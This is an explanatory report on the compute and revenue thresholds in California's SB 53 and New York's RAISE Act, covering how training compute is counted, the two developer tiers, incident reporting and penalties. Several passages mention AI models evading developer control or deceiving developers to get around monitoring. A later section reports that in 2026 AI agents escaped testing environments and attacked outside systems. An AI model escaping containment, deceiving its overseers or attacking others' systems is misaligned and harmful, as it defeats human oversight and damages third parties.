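# Compute and Revenue Thresholds in Frontier AI Statutes: California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

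## Frontier-only statutes and scope thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) address the risk that an advanced AI system contributes to a disaster, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack that no person is directing. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act that December. Both laws put their heaviest duties on developers that exceed two thresholds. The developer must have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its corporate group must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples. Nearly all other companies that build, sell or use AI products are outside the scope of both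 laws.

SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies because California's legislators wanted a law that tracks the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They explained this in the bill's opening findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces in full. The legislators also conceded that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The narrow scope therefore rests on a judgement that the worst dangers currently come from the biggest models, and that the legislature can act again if that changes. Much of the argument over these laws is about whether that judgement was right and how long it will remain so.

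A frontier-only statute regulates only the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Most AI bills in American statehouses work differently. When Newsom signed SB 53, MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislation, noted that the law regulates model developers, while other bills regulate "deployers", the businesses that use AI tools with their customers. Bills on algorithmic discrimination apply to any organization that uses AI, so they could cover an employer that screens job applicants with software but has never trained a model. Another New York law regulates a kind of product. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that operators of AI companions must regularly remind users that they are talking to a bot. The RAISE Act covers the employer or the companion service only if it also trains a frontier model. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)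 advises that buying an ordinary AI application does not by itself subject a business to the developer duties.

"Frontier" is a relative term, so both states use thresholds to define the scope of their AI laws. Under a threshold, the law applies if a measured quantity exceeds a fixed value. Both laws require "more than" the stated figure, so a group with revenue of exactly $500 million does not meet the revenue threshold. The main alternative is a standard such as "unreasonable risk", which someone has to interpret case by case, often after the harm has occurred.

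A threshold is useful because it lets a developer work out, in principle, whether a law will cover it before it starts training. SB 53 makes this an explicit aim. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how complicated the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The drawback is that a threshold measures danger only indirectly. Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations because no one can count a model's capacity for catastrophe in the same way, and they accept that some models will be misclassified as a result.

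### Why legislators count computation

Both statutes start from the foundation model, which they define as a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. This definition covers the models behind general chatbots but excludes a program that only looks for tumours in X-rays, however much computation went into it.

Training a foundation model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to improve those outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), but both statutes count integer operations too. They also count operations used in the developer's later modifications, such as fine-tuning. A foundation model whose total exceeds 10^26 operations is a frontier model,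 and anyone who has trained one or started to is a frontier developer.

A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Twenty thousand such processors running in parallel without a pause would need about two months. The laws reach so few companies partly because hardly any can afford this much computing.

The argument for using compute is that it has tracked capability; expense alone would be a poor reason to regulate. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis California legislators had in the bill's last week, attributes AI progress mostly to "scaling", the practice of improving models by putting more resources into training them. It reasons that the most advanced models at any given time are therefore generally those that took the most computation to train. A developer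 also has to plan its computing budget before a training run, but can learn what a model can do only by testing it during or after the run.

The phrase "at any given time" weakens the reasoning, because it supports a threshold that moves with the frontier, while 10^26 is a fixed number. The same analysis cites a projection from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review published in January 2025, that some models would use roughly 100 times the training compute of 2023 by 2026, and 10,000 times by 2030. If growth is anything like that, a threshold that was once above every model's training compute will end up well below that of the leading models, and more developers will cross it each year. Better training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. California's annual review is meant to address this kind of drift,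 but the department can only recommend a new number, and the legislature must pass another act to change it.

The 10^26 threshold comes from President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to include the results of their safety tests. This figure applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions, which the Secretary was also told to keep up to date. A lower interim threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but state bills had already adopted the 10^26 figure. California legislators had used it in SB 1047, the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and they used it again in SB 53. New York's act states the threshold in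 nearly the same words as the federal order.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk is the same in both laws, almost to the comma, as a comparison of SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from something that a frontier developer does with a frontier model, whether building, storing, using or deploying it. The feared outcome is that this contributes materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

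- give expert-level help with making or releasing a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- engage, with no meaningful human oversight, in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both large-scale harm and one of three kinds of conduct. Summaries often get this wrong. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an otherwise careful explainer, lists the harm and the kinds of conduct as alternatives. If a frontier model guides a novice through the release of a pathogen and 60 people die, that is the sort of event the definition describes. If thousands of separate fraudsters use the same model over a year to steal $2 billion, the thefts fall outside the definition because no single incident is large enough and because people directed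 each theft.

A risk also does not count if it comes from information available to anyone in substantially similar form outside a foundation model, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from harm involving a model and other software to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value does not count as property damage for these purposes.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" is also somewhat circular because it covers only frontier models. A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore cannot create "catastrophic risk" under the main part of either law, whatever it is able to do. The exception is the whistleblower part of SB 53, which uses a second definition that covers foundation models in general, so safety staff at a frontier developer are also protected when they report a danger from one of its smaller models. SB 53 also encourages, but does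 not require, frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models.

### What the laws require

The statutes mostly require disclosure. A developer above the revenue threshold must write, publish and comply with a safety framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and those above the revenue threshold must include more detail. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who work on these risks and report them, while New York's act has no whistleblower section. Each state's attorney general can seek penalties from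 developers above the revenue threshold. California's penalties can reach $1 million per violation, and New York's can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The Assembly committee's staff called SB 53 "very light-touch", which seems fair, because neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. A developer chooses its own methods, publishes them, and is liable if it departs from them. The reporting duty is also narrow. A theft of model weights (the trained parameters) or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm amounts to a catastrophe under the definition above. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic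 risk.

### Chapter amendments in New York

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53, but long stretches of the New York law now read like a copy of California's. This is because New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature has passed it.

While the bill was waiting, MultiState described how New York governors negotiate changes to bills that have already passed. By long-standing custom, lawmakers do not send a bill to the governor until the governor asks for it, which for a controversial bill can be as late as the last days of December. In the meantime, the governor can negotiate changes with the bill's sponsor and the legislative leaders. If they agree, the governor signs the bill exactly as it passed, and the leaders introduce a second bill containing the changes, which is called a chapter amendment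 once it becomes law. The changes may be technical, or they may gut the original. No formal rule requires legislators to keep the agreement, but according to MultiState, no legislature has yet broken one. Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any governor before her, on about one bill in seven.

Hochul approved the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the agreed amendments were made, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In the accompanying memorandum, she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then passed the second bill, S 8828, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

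S 8828 repealed the whole article that the December law had created and replaced it with a new one, so commentary from 2025 on the RAISE Act describes the repealed text. It also moved the effective date to 1 January 2027. The December text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which by a plain count was 19 March 2026, so the replacement seems to have come about a week after that date.

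### Where the two laws stood in early December 2026

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. On 10 November 2026, New York opened a portal where large frontier developers must register by the day the act takes effect, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs the portal and will receive the incident reports. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits.

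Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 sought a uniform national AI policy and discouraged state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The order does not itself override any state law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that a challenge would require further agency action or a court case.

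In California, the pressure is now for tougher rules. Over the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and attacked other organizations' systems. Newsom responded on 18 September by ordering state agencies to recommend stricter requirements, including a duty to report such loss-of-control incidents, because SB 53 sets a high bar for what developers must report (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The recommendations, released on 18 November, include independent testing, a state power to order emergency shutdowns, and a cut in the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

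The announcement, as carried in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), proposes baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Taken literally, this would end California's frontier-only approach, but the phrase comes from a press announcement, not a statutory definition, and may well be imprecise.

None of this had become law by early December. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026), four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and Newsom planned another executive order to help agencies prepare for the bills. California swears in a new legislature on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably be the one to decide whether to call a special session. He has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on".

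## How training compute is counted against the 10^26 line

A company that trains a model with close to 10^26 operations needs to know which operations count. Both statutes address this in two short definitions and leave much of the counting method to the developer.

### What goes into the count

Under the definition of a frontier model in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute counted against the 10^26 line "shall include" compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. New York copied this wording, although the bill on the New York State Senate's site prints the number as "10º26" instead of 10^26.

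The original training run, called pre-training, is the long stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, selected set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Neither statute defines "material modifications".

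The 10^26 line counts total operations, regardless of how fast they are performed, although the statutory phrase "computing power" usually suggests speed. A slow computer that runs for a year can perform more operations than a fast one that runs for a week. Each operation counts as one whatever its precision, even though an operation on 8-bit numbers takes fewer computing resources than one on 32-bit numbers.

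Future of Privacy Forum reads SB 53 as counting compute cumulatively, and National Law Review reads the New York act the same way. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a few months later applies reinforcement learning that takes another 2 × 10^25. The resulting model has a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is a frontier model, though neither stage would have crossed the line alone. The natural reading is that a model's total includes only its own training and that of the models it was built from. If the same developer instead made three specialised versions of the base model, using another 6 × 10^24 operations for each, every version would total 9.6 × 10^25 and none would cross the line, even though the developer had used 1.08 × 10^26 in all.

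Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommended counting only pre-training compute and leaving out the later stages. Their main reason was that research on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with compute, had used pre-training compute, so a combined total had no empirical basis. They also thought that fine-tuning added little to the total. It usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. Finally, developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting after every round would be a burden.

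Compute used after pre-training can no longer be assumed to be small. In July 2025, xAI described the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as running at pre-training scale. If both stages take the same number of operations, a count of pre-training alone misses half the total. Heim and Koessler themselves cited estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The legislators' cumulative count therefore looks like the better choice for models made in 2026, although recounting is a burden for a company that releases modified versions every few weeks.

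### "Initiated the training" and "intends to use"

A company becomes a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, provided that it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. A company that starts a run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day. A company that has only bought the chips and designed the model is still outside the definition, because it has not started training.

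A developer leaves plenty of evidence of how much compute it intends to use. Heim and Koessler note that a leading training run can need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so companies carefully estimate the compute beforehand from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a low 2024 rental price and excluding staff and later training, and few companies would spend that much without a written plan.

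The definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" are not fully consistent. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so read literally, a half-finished model does not yet qualify. Yet the definition of a frontier developer refers to initiating the training of a frontier model, which makes sense only if an unfinished model can be one. The difference could matter for incident reports, which concern a developer's frontier models. If a model escaped its developer's control a third of the way through training and someone died as a result, the developer would have no duty to report under the literal reading. That reading would also leave the words about initiating training with very little effect, and a court would probably prefer one that gives them some.

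A company that abandons a run is harder to classify. Suppose it stops a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations at 4 × 10^25 because the results are disappointing. It has initiated training, and neither statute provides for a frontier developer to lose that status. But it has not used 10^26 operations and no longer intends to. The better argument is that it no longer meets the definition, because the words about use and intention qualify the words about initiating training, though a cautious lawyer might still advise it to keep complying.

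If a developer discards a training run after 7 × 10^25 operations and starts again with fresh parameters, a second run of the same size brings the total to 1.4 × 10^26, but the finished model contains the results of only the second run. The statutes count the compute used to train a particular model, which suggests that the discarded run does not count. The answer is less clear if the developer restarts from a copy saved partway through the first run, because some of that run's work then survives in the final model.

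### Estimating from parameters and data

There are two standard ways to estimate the total. Most developers could use either, and outsiders use whichever fits the information they have.

One method starts from the model. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To predict the next token, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. That makes two operations plus four, which gives the usual formula:

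training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This approximation leaves out, for instance, some of the computation that relates the tokens in a long passage to one another. But it is simple, and a developer can apply it before training starts.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is 38% of the line. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to cross it with a model of that size.

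Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. The statutes count operations, and unused experts perform none, so the formula should include only the parameters that help process a given token, called active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the 10^26 line. Using the total number of parameters would give 6 × 10^25, about eighteen times too many.

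This design can keep a developer far below the line. Mistral Large 4, a 2026 model with 49 billion active parameters, would need about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations (10^26 divided by 6 × 49 billion), nearly 22 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Reinforcement learning and other later training would reduce the pre-training data needed to cross the line, but they would have to use an enormous amount of compute to close the gap.

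### Estimating from chips and time

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second that a chip can perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice, where chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for each other. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching the 10^26 line would take about 530,000 chip-weeks at peak speed, or 1.3 million at 40% utilisation.

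An estimate based on chip-hours can wrongly classify a model as a frontier model if it ignores utilisation. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which each have a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second at the precision Meta mainly used. Multiplying these figures gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the line. The formula based on parameters gives 3.8 × 10^25, well below the line, which implies that the chips did useful work at roughly 35% of their peak speed.

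Two careful engineers could reach totals that differ by a third for the same model, depending on whether they count repeated operations. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again when needed. In its fullest form, this repeats the whole prediction step and raises the number of operations per parameter and token from six to eight. A model that the standard formula puts at 8 × 10^25 operations would then have actually taken about 1.07 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The statutory phrase "trained using" seems to support counting every operation the chips performed. Heim and Koessler also define training compute as all the operations executed, but the method they recommend calculates it from the model's design and data, which would normally leave out the repeated operations.

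They acknowledged in 2024 that there was no standardised method for counting training compute, but they did not think the details were critical, because the compute used in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year. At that rate, a 30% error changes the date on which a developer crosses the line by little more than two months. This reasoning holds for a company whose models keep getting bigger, but not for one that plans to stay at around 9 × 10^25, where the choice of method decides whether the law applies.

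### Epoch AI's estimates

Leading developers often keep their parameter counts and token totals secret, so outsiders have to estimate them from executives' remarks, the size of data centres and the prices charged to use a model. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of AI models, publishes many of the best-known estimates. It estimated that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the line.

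Epoch grades its confidence in each estimate, and even the top grade allows for an error of about a factor of three in either direction. Lower grades allow for a factor of ten or thirty. A factor of three would place Grok 4 between 1.7 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^27, entirely above the line, but a factor of ten would extend the range down to 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. For a model with a central estimate of 2 × 10^26, even a factor of three would extend the range below the line. Epoch's figures are good enough to show which companies are likely to be frontier developers, but they could not prove that a particular model near the line is a frontier model.

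Epoch also concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. According to Epoch, OpenAI got more improvement for its money by training a smaller model further than it would have from another huge pre-training run. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

The laws attach some consequences to the company and others to the model. Training one model above the line makes a company a frontier developer, and it remains one even if its next model uses less compute. Transparency reports are due only for frontier models, so a frontier developer could release its most capable model yet, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and owe no report for it. The GPT-5 estimate is a reason to doubt that each new flagship model will use more training compute than the last.

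### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Neither statute mentions the computation used to produce this data. Heim and Koessler note that the European Union's AI Act includes synthetic data generation among the activities that count, though it does so in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's binding articles.

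Developers in California and New York can argue that generating training data is preparation for training, like collecting web pages, and that the statutory list leaves it out. The opposing argument is that the words "shall include" could introduce a list of examples rather than a complete list. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 400 billion active parameters would use about 8 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens, or 8% of the line. Counting those operations would matter only to a developer already close to the line.

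Reinforcement learning raises a similar question about whether to count the computing used to generate text, because the model must generate attempts before they can be scored. Suppose all attempts are equally long and the developer updates the parameters using only one in four. For every four tokens generated, the model performs about eight operations per parameter to generate them and six to learn from the one used. Counting only the updates would miss more than half the computation. The statutory text gives more guidance here than it does on synthetic data, since it refers to "computing for" reinforcement learning, which requires the attempts.

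Knowledge distillation involves far larger amounts of compute. It means training a smaller "student" model on a larger "teacher" model or its outputs so that the student gains similar abilities. For example, a student with 49 billion active parameters might be trained on 15 trillion tokens generated by a teacher that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The student's own training takes about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of the 10^26 line. With the teacher's training added, the total is more than double the line.

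Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute to avoid a gap in enforcement. Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, concedes that this would blur the boundary between models. The present text is also hard to read that way. A student trained from fresh parameters is a new model with its own original training run, so it is hard to call it a modification of the teacher. If a developer instead makes the student by cutting parts out of the teacher and training what remains, "material modifications" fits much better, and the teacher's compute probably counts. In New York, the legislative history is also evidence against adding the teacher's compute. The December 2025 text had a separate clause, described in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, for distilled models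 that cost more than $5 million to train, and the 2026 amendment repealed it.

### Companies that fine-tune another company's model

Curl also asks about businesses that build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. His example is Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes a Qwen model for customer service, does it have to count the operations Alibaba used to train the model?

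Curl thinks the statute seems to require this, because the count covers the original training run as well as the fine-tuning. If the Qwen model is above the line, Airbnb might technically be a frontier developer, and its revenue is well above $500 million. Airbnb might also be unable to tell whether the model is above the line, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used.

This reading is plausible for the model but much weaker for the company. The definition of a frontier developer requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to exceed the line. Alibaba used the compute for pre-training, and Airbnb used only the small amount needed for fine-tuning. On the plain words, Airbnb could own a frontier model without being a frontier developer. SB 53 also supports this conclusion by directing the Department of Technology to recommend updates so that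 "frontier developer" covers those "who are themselves at the frontier", which does not describe a home-rental company adapting a chatbot.

SB 1047, the vetoed 2024 bill, treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as covered in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least a stated amount of compute, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*. SB 53 has no separate rule for fine-tuned models, so whether they are covered depends on its general definitions.

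If the definition is read to exclude Airbnb, Curl worries that application companies such as Cursor (coding) and Harvey (legal work) could fine-tune powerful open-weight models and offer products near the frontier with little oversight. The wording may even allow a frontier model to exist without a frontier developer. For example, one company could train and publish a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company could improve it with another 6 × 10^25. The improved model would have a total of 1.4 × 10^26, but neither company would have used more than 10^26 operations itself.

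Both laws count affiliates' revenue together with the developer's, but the compute definition refers only to a "person". If one subsidiary handles pre-training and another handles reinforcement learning, each could claim that its own share is below the line. New York's law partly addresses this by defining a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". SB 53's list of definitions does not include the word. A judge in either state would probably be unsympathetic to a corporate group that split a single project this way.

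Curl proposes counting all the compute behind a model but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. Someone would have to decide what "substantial" means, and the test would lose some of the precision that makes a numerical line attractive.

### Guidance from the two states

Curl wanted officials to settle such questions before the laws took effect. He writes that California's Department of Technology can update the definition, but the department can only advise the legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments replaced this power with annual recommendations from the department.

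The California Department of Technology accepted public comments on all three definitions (frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer) until 1 June 2026. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, repeats the statutory wording and gives no method for counting. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no filed recommendations. Under SB 53, the department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes, so they could come to include a federal counting rule.

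New York can act faster because its act authorises the DIGIT office to adopt rules that implement the law. The office presumably cannot replace 10^26 with another number, but it could well have the power to decide whether synthetic data or repeated calculations count toward the threshold. From 2028, the office must also include any recommended changes to the act in its annual report.

For now, developers have to choose a method and be ready to defend it. National Law Review's guide from late November 2026 mentions department guidance on quarterly filing deadlines. On compute, it advises each company to write a memorandum recording its "computing assumptions". This is a formality for a developer at 5 × 10^26, but one at 9 × 10^25 would need to explain how it treated reinforcement learning attempts, repeated calculations and any model it built on, because a different choice on any of these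 could put it over 10^26.

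## The revenue test, the two tiers and the developers covered

A company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model falls into one of two tiers, depending on its revenue. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts a frontier developer in the upper tier if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. New York's definition is the same. An earlier draft of SB 53 used $100 million.

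### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is what a business takes in from its customers before it subtracts any costs, so a lab can lose billions of dollars a year and still be a large frontier developer. Neither law limits the figure to AI products or to sales within the state, so revenue from online shopping, advertising or rocket launches also counts. Money raised by selling shares does not count, because it is capital rather than revenue.

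The laws do not define "gross revenues" any further, which could matter to a company near the threshold. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a lab's models through a cloud company that keeps 20%. The lab reports revenue of $600 million if accounting rules treat it as the seller, or $480 million if they treat the cloud company as the seller. It is also unclear whether interest counts. A lab with $15 billion in the bank could earn $600 million a year at 4%. Companies usually report interest separately from revenue, but some tax rules include it in gross receipts.

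An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control, whether directly or through other companies. A new subsidiary with no sales of its own is therefore in the upper tier from the start if it trains a frontier model and its parent had $600 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates can also be in quite different businesses. The founder of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, so the fund's revenue would count toward DeepSeek's total.

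Neither law defines "control". A majority shareholding would normally be enough, but a 30% stake with a board seat is harder to classify. Amazon and Google own minority stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI each earn far more than $500 million themselves, so their tier is the same whether or not these investors control them. For a young lab with little revenue and one very large investor, the tier could depend on whether that investor has control.

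The affiliate rule does not apply to compute, so OpenAI's training runs would not make Microsoft a frontier developer even if Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

The revenue test also applies to non-commercial organizations. A large Californian university that runs hospitals can have several billion dollars in revenue, and SB 53 does not exempt academic research. If such a university trained a frontier model, it would probably be in the upper tier. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the current RAISE Act, exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

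### The time lag

Both laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year, so a developer's tier can change only on 1 January unless its affiliates change. Suppose a lab has no revenue in 2026, releases a frontier model in early 2027 and earns $2 billion from it that year. It stays in the lower tier throughout 2027 because it had no revenue in 2026, and enters the upper tier on 1 January 2028. If its revenue falls to $100 million in 2028, it stays in the upper tier until 1 January 2029.

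The lag gives a growing company time to prepare, and neither law adds a grace period. On 1 January, the lab in this example must have a published safety framework. It also needs a current registration in New York if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. A lab that earned $2 billion will have known for months that these duties were coming, but one with revenue of about $500 million may not know its tier until its accountants close the year's books, some weeks after the duties begin.

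An acquisition could move a lab into the upper tier sooner. The statutory phrase "together with its affiliates" most naturally refers to the affiliates a developer has now. On that reading, if a large technology group bought a small frontier lab in June, the lab would enter the upper tier that month because of the group's revenue from the year before. The statutes do not address this case directly, and a lawyer could argue that only companies affiliated during the earlier year should count.

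### Booked revenue and run rates

Press reports about AI companies often give annualised revenue, or run rate, instead of revenue for a full year. A common method is to multiply the latest month's sales by 12. This is a reasonable way to describe a fast-growing company, but the statutes don't use it.

Suppose a lab sells $5 million of services in January 2027 and its monthly sales grow by $5 million every month, reaching $60 million in December. Its revenue for 2027 is $390 million, so it stays in the lower tier throughout 2028, even though headlines would place it well over the threshold based on its December run rate of $720 million. If it keeps selling at least $60 million a month, it enters the upper tier in January 2029, two years after its first sale.

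A run rate above $500 million therefore does not show that a developer is in the upper tier. The difference between run rate and annual revenue no longer matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenue is many times the threshold.

### Four combinations of compute and revenue

The two tests give four possible results:

- A developer above both thresholds is in the upper tier and has all the duties.
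- A developer above the compute threshold only is in the lower tier and has a few of them.
- A company above the revenue threshold only has no duties under either law. This group includes supermarket chains and banks, but also any technology company whose own models all stay at or below 10^26 operations.
- A company below both thresholds has no duties either.

The revenue test applies only to companies that already meet the definition of a frontier developer, but some summaries omit the compute test in that definition. The Paypers describes large frontier developers as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes California's law similarly. Read literally, these descriptions would cover thousands of businesses that have never trained a model.

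### Duties and penalties by tier

The table compares the main duties and penalties in the two statutes.

| | California, lower tier | California, upper tier | New York, lower tier | New York, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
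| Safety framework | None | Publish, follow and review yearly | None | Publish, follow and review yearly |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | None | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the state accepts |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
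| Incidents with imminent danger of death or serious injury | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Alert an authority within 24 hours | Alert an authority within 24 hours |
| Ban on materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and the framework | About catastrophic risk | About catastrophic risk and the framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation; notice of rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel | No provision | No provision |
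| Registration | None | None | None | Renew at least every two years; pay a share of the state's costs |
| Civil penalty sought by the attorney general | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Penalty for registration failures | None | None | None | $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of costs |

The lower tier's transparency report contains very little about safety. It must give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Most of this would appear on an ordinary product page. Only upper-tier developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators took part. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer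 Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) understates this difference when it calls the lower tier's version "less stringent".

The upper tier's duties are nearly the same in both states. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the required frameworks identical. Both must cover the same ten subjects, but California's law requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each one, while New York's requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

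### Whether penalties reach the lower tier

Neither act's civil penalties apply to the lower tier. California's penalty section begins "A large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit", and New York's also applies only to "a large frontier developer". Both sections penalize failure to report a critical safety incident, although the duty to report applies to both tiers. Since the drafters used the broader term "frontier developer" for the reporting duty, the narrower term in the penalty sections looks deliberate.

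A lower-tier developer that hides a fatal loss-of-control incident breaks the law in either state, but neither act sets a penalty for that violation.

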